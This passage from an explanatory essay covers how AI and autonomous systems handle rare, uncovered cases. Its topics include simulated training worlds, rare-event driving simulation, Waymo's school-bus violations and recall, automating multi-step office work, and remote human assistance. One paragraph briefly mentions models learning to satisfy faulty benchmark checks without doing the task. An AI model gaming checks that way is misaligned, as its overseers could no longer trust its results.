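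Simpler worlds are easier to build but may not improve a model. Pandya and colleagues trained one model on short, self-contained tasks and another on tasks whose steps depend on one another, for the same two kinds of website. On a recipe site, success fell from 80% to 75% with the simple tasks and rose from 80% to 85% with the dependent ones. On a site for AI models, it stayed at 48% with the simple tasks and rose to 65% with the dependent ones. Each test had only a few dozen tasks, so the drop on the recipe site amounts to about two tasks. The comparison shows no benefit from the simple worlds, but it is weak evidence that they do harm.

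Faults in a generated world can also look like failures of the model. In Echoverse's copy of a holiday-rental site, agents couldn't operate the control for the number of guests, so correct bookings were impossible. Repairing the control raised the share of affected bookings that could be completed from 48% to 78%. In the team-messaging world, the success check no longer matched the data, and only 34% of tasks could be graded until agents corrected the check. After two rounds of repairs to the rental world, a model trained there succeeded on 38.5% of that world's tasks, up from 16.2%. The repairs also changed the tasks, so the two figures don't measure the model alone.

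People can miss such faults even when they check extensively. 虎嗅网 reports that OpenAI audited 138 problems from SWE-bench Verified, a hand-screened programming benchmark, and found serious faults in 59.4% of them. A model that trains on a faulty check may learn to satisfy the check without doing the task. Barber and Denain's interviewees named resistance to this kind of cheating as the most important mark of quality, and said the main bottleneck was maintaining quality while producing more tasks.

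Echoverse gets its basic scenarios from people, so it is unlikely to produce a type of situation far from any they described. It can add variety within those scenarios, especially where it uses real data, such as the listings and reviews in the rental world. The two worlds for single skills came from failures that Pandya and colleagues saw in their own tests. This suggests that it is sensible to use failures in use to find missing skills, and the generator to create many ways to practise them.

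### Simulating rare dangers

Engineers can make a driving simulator produce dangerous cases more often than they occur on the road, then correct for the difference when estimating crash rates. Suppose a car cuts in dangerously close in one of every 10,000 ordinary runs. The engineer changes the settings so that it happens in one of every 100, and counts each run with such a cut-in as a hundredth of a run. If 1,000 altered runs contain ten of these cut-ins and two end in a crash, the estimated rate of such crashes is 2 × 0.01/1,000, or one in 50,000 ordinary runs. In 1,000 ordinary runs, the engineer would probably not have seen even one of these cut-ins.

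Statisticians call this *importance sampling*. The same correction applies to Novikov's training mixtures. In the plan for 20 examples, the rarest type makes up 19.8% of the training but 5% of the cases in use. A developer who wants the training to reflect the real frequencies would give each example of that type about a quarter of the normal weight.

Settings that produce danger are hard to find. *Scalable End-to-End Autonomous Vehicle Testing via Rare-event Simulation* (O'Kelly, Sinha and colleagues, 2018) describes a program that searches for them. It runs the simulator, picks out the most dangerous runs, such as the worst 1%, and shifts the settings towards the ones used in those runs. After repeating this many times, it runs the simulator with the final settings and weights each result by how likely that run would have been in ordinary traffic.

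O'Kelly and colleagues tested the method on about 2 km of simulated motorway with six vehicles. The search shifted toward cases in which other vehicles boxed in the tested car and those behind it drove about 20% faster. It produced 2 to 20 times as many dangerous cases as ordinary simulation. For a car that steered by camera, 50,000 weighted runs gave an estimated rate of 5.9 per 100,000 for the rarest events tested, with a standard error of 1.8. The same number of ordinary runs gave 11.3, with a standard error of 4.6.

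This search saves computation on types of situation that the simulator already contains, but it doesn't add new types. The program could vary the vehicles' positions, angles, speeds and driving styles, so it might find a dangerous combination that no engineer had imagined, but it could never find a sofa on the road because the simulator didn't include one. O'Kelly and colleagues also kept the search close to ordinary human driving so that the cases stayed realistic and the weights reliable, which ruled out very strange behaviour.

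The results also depend on the measure of danger. O'Kelly and colleagues calculated the time to a collision from the centre of the tested car. A vehicle scraping the car's side gets closer to the centre than one hitting its front or back, so the search favoured sideswipes. Engineers who built training scenarios from these results would have overrepresented sideswipes.

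## What can be done about the cases that stay uncovered?

Even a developer who chooses training scenarios well will leave out some types of situations, and the system will encounter some of them in use. The developer can fix each failure after it appears, keep the system out of situations it handles badly, or have a person take over.

### The same danger from 100 types or 100,000

In the 2018 NASA presentation, Koopman imagined two worlds in which a self-driving car meets a dangerous surprise once every million miles. The surprises come from 100 equally common types in one world and 100,000 equally common types in the other. In each world, the developer drives a billion test miles, about 25 round trips on every road in the world, and then repairs every fault found. Koopman assumed one critical mishap per 100 million miles and set the test distance at ten times that.

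| | 100 types | 100,000 types |
|---|---|---|
| Distance between surprises of the same type | 100 million miles | 100 billion miles |
| Surprises during the test | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Different types among them | 100 | about 995 |
| Share of surprises left after the repairs | almost none | 99% |
| Distance between surprises after the repairs | billions of miles | 1.01 million miles |

If there are 100 types, each turns up about ten times during the test, but if there are 100,000, only about 1% turn up at all, and the repaired car is practically as dangerous as before.

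The two cars have the same safety record until the repairs, but the developer can tell the two worlds apart by counting the types of surprise seen exactly once. If there are 100 types, almost certainly none would appear exactly once among the 1,000 surprises. If there are 100,000, about 990 would, so the Good-Turing estimate of the uncovered share would be 99%.

Repairs are also harder to check in the world with 100,000 types. After a repair, the same type wouldn't be expected again for 100 billion miles, so the developer could test the repair only in simulation or on a closed track.

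The types of real surprises are unlikely to be equally common. If their frequencies followed a Zipf law, the growth law for random collection implies that the repairs would increase the distance between surprises from one million miles to about 11 million with s = 1.5, or 1.7 million with s = 1.1. All these figures assume that every repair works.

### A fault that outlasted its repair

Waymo's trouble with school buses is an example of a repair that fell short. Every US state requires drivers in both directions to stop for a school bus stopped on a two-lane road without a median. On September 22, 2025, a driverless Waymo car in Atlanta stopped for a bus, then drove around its front and down its far side while students were getting off.

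The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the US regulator of vehicle safety, opened an inquiry that October. Its opening document, *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025), states that the fleet drives about two million miles a week and that similar earlier incidents are highly likely.

According to NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), Waymo traced the fault to a software release of August 20. The cars already had a feature to stop them from blocking buses and other priority vehicles. The August release changed how the software predicted the movements of other road users. After that, a car waiting for a school bus sometimes calculated that it was in the way and drove on.

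Waymo updated all 3,067 affected vehicles between November 5 and 17 and filed a recall in December, but the violations continued. Austin's school district had documented at least 19 by the time of the recall and 23 by late January, according to *Schools Flag Safety Incidents As Driverless Cars Enter More Cities* (Blad, 2026).

In November 2026, NHTSA opened a new inquiry into whether the repair was adequate. Most of the incidents it had identified came after the repair, according to a Reuters report in Claims Journal, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026). The repair may still have reduced the rate of incidents. Nearly a year had passed since the repair, while the faulty release had spread only about two months before it. Even if the repair had halved the monthly rate, most incidents could have come after it.

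NHTSA keeps the total confidential (Bot Mutiny, *NHTSA Says Most Waymo School Bus Incidents It Counted Came After the Software Fix*, 2026), so outsiders can't compare the rates. Waymo says it has made significant improvements and received no citations since March. If so, the citations stopped about six months after the first known incident. At the pace NHTSA reported, the fleet would have driven about 50 million miles in that time.

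School buses are common. Waymo's chief safety officer said in January that its cars handled thousands of encounters with them each week, which is on the order of one per thousand miles, and Tech Brew describes them as too common to count as an edge case. The episode is therefore weak evidence about the tail, but it shows that a type can drop out of coverage. Under the growth laws, a type stays covered once somebody has built it, but here a change in one part of the software broke behaviour that depended on another part. To guard against this, a developer has to rerun old scenarios after every change, and the number to rerun grows with coverage.

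Waymo's cars met so many school buses that the company could find out within weeks whether its fix had worked. For a type of situation that the whole fleet meets once a year, the same check would take years.

Nobody has established why incidents continued after the repair. Koopman speculates that the cause is end-to-end learning, in which one trained network turns sensor data into driving decisions. If such a network learns a bad behavior, engineers may struggle to work out which training data would correct it. This explanation doesn't fit the original fault very well, since Waymo traced that fault to a particular feature.

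Waymo could also have kept its cars off the road during school pick-up and drop-off hours, as the Austin and Atlanta districts asked. It refused to suspend service in Austin because it believed the repair was sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). The company also says that its cars are safer around school buses than human drivers are. School Bus Fleet's *NTSB Determines Human Error Led to Waymo's Illegal School Bus Passing* (2026) reports that Austin has recorded thousands of violations in a school year, the vast majority by people. But there are far more human drivers than Waymo cars, so a fair comparison would require knowing how many stopped buses each group encountered.

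### How reliable does a product have to be?

More generally, if most of a product's value lies in the tail, fixing problems as they appear can't capture that value. For example, if a car needs a person to prevent an accident on one trip in 100, someone has to sit behind the wheel on all 100 trips, so the car saves the commuter hardly any time.

On this view, the faults that remain after the easy repairs arise when several parts of the system interact. A car with 100 parts has about 1.2 billion groups of six, and repairing the fault in one group may not help with the next. But most of those groups may never cause trouble, so the number of possible failures doesn't determine how often failures happen. A failure can also have a much simpler cause, such as software that mistakes a woman pushing a bicycle for one riding it.

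People who favor fixing faults after release point to the largest technology companies, which release software with many faults, fix them as users report them and still earn a great deal. Critics answer that those faults seldom kill anyone. Where failure would do great damage, engineers try to prevent it by writing exhaustive tests, trying to break the system on purpose or proving mathematically that the program meets its specification.

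Both sides can be right if usefulness rises steeply once the failure rate drops below some threshold, and the threshold differs from field to field. Suppose that a product which fails 0.1% of the time wins 1% of its possible customers, one that fails 0.01% of the time wins half of them, and one that fails 0.001% of the time wins nearly all. The value then comes late, as the critics say, but repair can still reach it if the developer can afford two more tenfold reductions. The growth laws give the cost of each one:

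| s | Types needed for a tenfold reduction, ordered building | Cases needed, random collection |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 10 times as many | 100 times as many |
| 1.5 | 100 times | 1,000 times |
| 1.2 | 100,000 times | 1 million times |
| 1.1 | 10 billion times | 100 billion times |

A developer who fixes problems as they appear is collecting types at random, so the last column applies. A web company with a hundred million users can gather 1,000 times as many cases far more easily than a company with a few thousand taxis. This difference may explain much of the disagreement, since people who have worked on web software have seen this approach succeed.

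The threshold for cars may also be higher than their developers expected. Russell Ong of iMerit, which labels driving data, told Tech Brew that many executives would be comfortable with 99.9%, but that carmakers have found the threshold is closer to 99.997%. Moving from 99.9% to 99.997% means reducing failures 33-fold, which would take about 37,000 times as many randomly collected cases if s = 1.5.

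### Why 90% of the conditions was not 90% of the loans

In office work, coverage can look high while few jobs get finished, because a job often has many steps. A mortgage startup wanted to automate loan approvals. Each loan had to meet a list of conditions, and the company expected to automate at least 90% of these conditions, weighted by how often they came up. That proved feasible, but most loans still needed a person because they had at least one uncommon complication, such as income from a side job or alimony, an unfinished roof repair, or a former spouse on the title.

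If a job has ten independent steps, each with a 95% chance of belonging to a covered type, the chance that all ten are covered is 0.95^10, or about 60%.

| Coverage of each step | 5 steps | 10 steps | 20 steps | 50 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59% | 35% | 12% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% | 36% | 8% |
| 99% | 95% | 90% | 82% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 99% | 98% | 95% |

At 90% coverage of each step, most seven-step jobs are left incomplete. To finish 90% of ten-step jobs instead of 60%, the builder must raise coverage of each step from 95% to about 99%. With s = 1.5, that takes about 23 times as many types, even if the builder covers the most common ones first.

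Steps are rarely independent. The share of ten-step jobs that are fully covered could range from 50%, if no job has more than one uncovered step, to 95%, if all the uncovered steps fall in the same jobs. A company can use its process logs to find out where it lies in this range.

An incomplete job still has some value if a person can finish it quickly. Suppose each of the ten steps takes a person ten minutes, so that doing the whole job by hand takes 100 minutes. With 95% coverage and independent steps, the average time a person spends on each job depends on how the hand-off works:

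| What the person does | Average time per job |
|---|---|
| Only the uncovered steps | 5 minutes |
| The uncovered steps, after 30 minutes' reading for each incomplete job | 17 minutes |
| Every incomplete job from the beginning | 40 minutes |
| Every job from the beginning, because the system can't tell which are incomplete | 100 minutes |

The mortgage company's loan applications were hard to hand over to a person because the conditions depended on one another. A document might be acceptable only if the borrower had a second document and lacked a third, so the person had to understand the whole application to settle any part of it. The company had also hoped to give borrowers an instant answer, and waiting for a person made that impossible.

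### Handing the case to a person

A robotaxi can't keep a person in the driver's seat for the rare case without losing its purpose. Its operator can employ *remote assistants*, who watch through the car's sensors and answer its questions from a distance. Koopman argues that robotaxis aren't currently viable without them, except under very restricted conditions, and that their use amounts to an admission that nobody can train a car for every edge case. For such a service to be safe, Koopman sets four conditions:

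1. The car has to know when to ask for help.
2. The assistant has to understand the scene, including what happened before the call. A pedestrian on the ground may have tripped, or the car may have hit them.
3. The assistant needs enough time to resolve the problem and enough control over the car to do it.
4. The company has to keep the assistants' own mistakes rare through training, qualification and monitoring, because the car often has no way to correct them.

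All other measures depend on the car asking for help when it meets a situation it can't handle. Koopman wrote in *Heavy Tail Ceiling Problem for AV Testing* that a vehicle needs a way to detect surprises. This is difficult because machine-learning systems tend to be overconfident in situations they haven't learned to handle.

A working detector could greatly reduce failures that happen without a call for help. Suppose 1% of cases are uncovered, the system fails all of them, and the detector recognises nine in ten. These failures would then drop from 1% of all cases to 0.1%. To get the same reduction by ordered building, the developer would need 100 times as many types if s = 1.5 and ten billion times as many if s = 1.1.

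The detector will also raise false alarms. If it flags 2% of the covered cases as well, people receive about 2.9% of all cases, and roughly two thirds of those need no help. If the assistants give a wrong answer 5% of the time and the car follows it, they fail to fix about 0.045% of all cases and cause failures in about 0.1% that the car would have handled correctly by itself, so in this example unnecessary questions do more harm than wrong answers to the necessary ones.

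*Automated Driving System-Equipped Vehicle Passed School Bus Loading Student Passengers* (2026), a preliminary report by the National Transportation Safety Board, describes what seems to have happened in Austin on January 12, 2026. A Waymo car stopped for a school bus with flashing red lights and extended stop arms. It then sent a remote assistant a question about whether this was a school bus with active signals. The assistant, in Michigan, answered "No", and the car drove past the bus. Five ordinary passenger cars also passed the bus, and nobody crashed. The Waymo car's stop was correct and its question was sensible, but the wrong answer led it to commit a violation.

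Companies compare remote assistance to phoning a friend, whose advice the car can reject. Koopman (2026), in *Solving Edge Cases with Remote Assistance*, replies that the car apparently doesn't reject bad advice about school buses. Koopman adds that a machine, unlike a person who phones a friend, can't be accountable for what follows. Koopman wants the remote assistant and the employer to be accountable for any error that a human driver would be accountable for, to the extent that they could have avoided the harm.

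A second opinion would help with answers that allow a car to move. If two assistants each erred 5% of the time, independently of each other, both would be wrong in 0.25% of cases. The benefit would be much smaller if the same blurred picture misled both.

The number of assistants matters as well. Suppose 3,000 cars each need one minute of help every two hours. On average, 25 cars need help at the same time. Calls about unrelated rare situations average out over a large fleet, so demand stays close to that number. But if a power cut disables the traffic lights, a single cause could make a third of the fleet, or 1,000 cars, ask for help at once. Koopman's slides list such mass disruptions among the problems that robotaxi companies have to plan for.

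### Which work can wait for help?

An office assistant can meet most of Koopman's conditions more easily than a driverless car can. For example, it has more time to get help, since a request for customs papers can usually wait until the next morning. A remote driving assistant may need tens of seconds to understand a scene, and a car at 35 miles an hour covers about 300 metres in 20 seconds, so the car has to make itself safe before help arrives. Sometimes it has no time to ask for help. In January 2026, a child in Santa Monica ran into the road from behind a double-parked car. A Waymo car braked from about 17 miles an hour to under 6 before it hit the child, who had minor injuries, according to the company's statement and federal regulators quoted by Blad.

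Either driving or office work can be easier to help with, depending on how much context the helper needs. A driving assistant may have to know about a "road closed" sign a quarter of a mile back, but can often resolve the problem with one answer. An office worker may have plenty of time but need an hour to read the correspondence behind a single decision. If the system passes on its notes and the relevant documents, the worker can start sooner, but the notes may mislead if the system has misunderstood the case.

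New types of situation also keep appearing in both kinds of work. Koopman's driving examples include detours around bridge repairs, street closures for foot races and the local custom of the Pittsburgh left. A fleet that moves to another city encounters new customs all at once. In an office, new types come from products, regulations and software updates. An employer usually learns of these in advance and can delay some of them.

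New types keep the uncovered share above a minimum. Suppose types less than a year old make up 5% of cases, new ones arrive steadily, and the developer needs two months to cover each one. At any moment, about 0.8% of cases then belong to new types that are not yet covered, however many older types the developer has covered. With a six-month delay, that share is 2.5%. Once the uncovered share is near this minimum, covering new types faster helps more than building scenarios for old rare types.

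Hand-off can shorten the delay because the developer learns the right response from each case a person resolves, without having to wait for a harmful failure. But people who see only the cases handed off may get too little practice with ordinary cases to judge the unusual ones well.

Office work tolerates low coverage best when requests are separate and can wait, and when mistakes are easy to correct. In the imagined company with 45,000 requests a year, an assistant that covers the 100 most common types reduces the number people handle from 180 to about 55 per working day. As long as the assistant recognises which requests it doesn't cover, the company saves more than half of the work without covering the other 900 types. An assistant that drafts replies can also save time despite a fairly high failure rate, if somebody reads each draft before it goes out.

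In other office work, as in driving, mistakes can be impossible to undo. In August 2012, the trading firm Knight Capital deployed faulty software that sent unintended orders to the stock market for about 45 minutes. The losses ended the firm's independence. Paying a fraudster, deleting records or sending confidential files to the wrong person can also be irreversible.

The more an error would cost, the lower its probability should be before a system acts alone. If handing a case to a person costs $30, the system should do so whenever the chance of an error is greater than $30 divided by the cost of the error. That threshold is 50% for a mistake that takes $60 of work to correct and 0.1% for one that costs $30,000.

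Nobody can check the stricter standard on a rare type. Showing with 95% confidence that a system fails less than 0.1% of the time takes about 3,000 cases without an error, and a type that comes up six times a year would take 500 years to supply them. For expensive and irreversible actions, a company can instead use the action itself to decide when to hand off to a person. A rule that a person must approve every payment to a new account works even if the system doesn't detect that the case is unusual.
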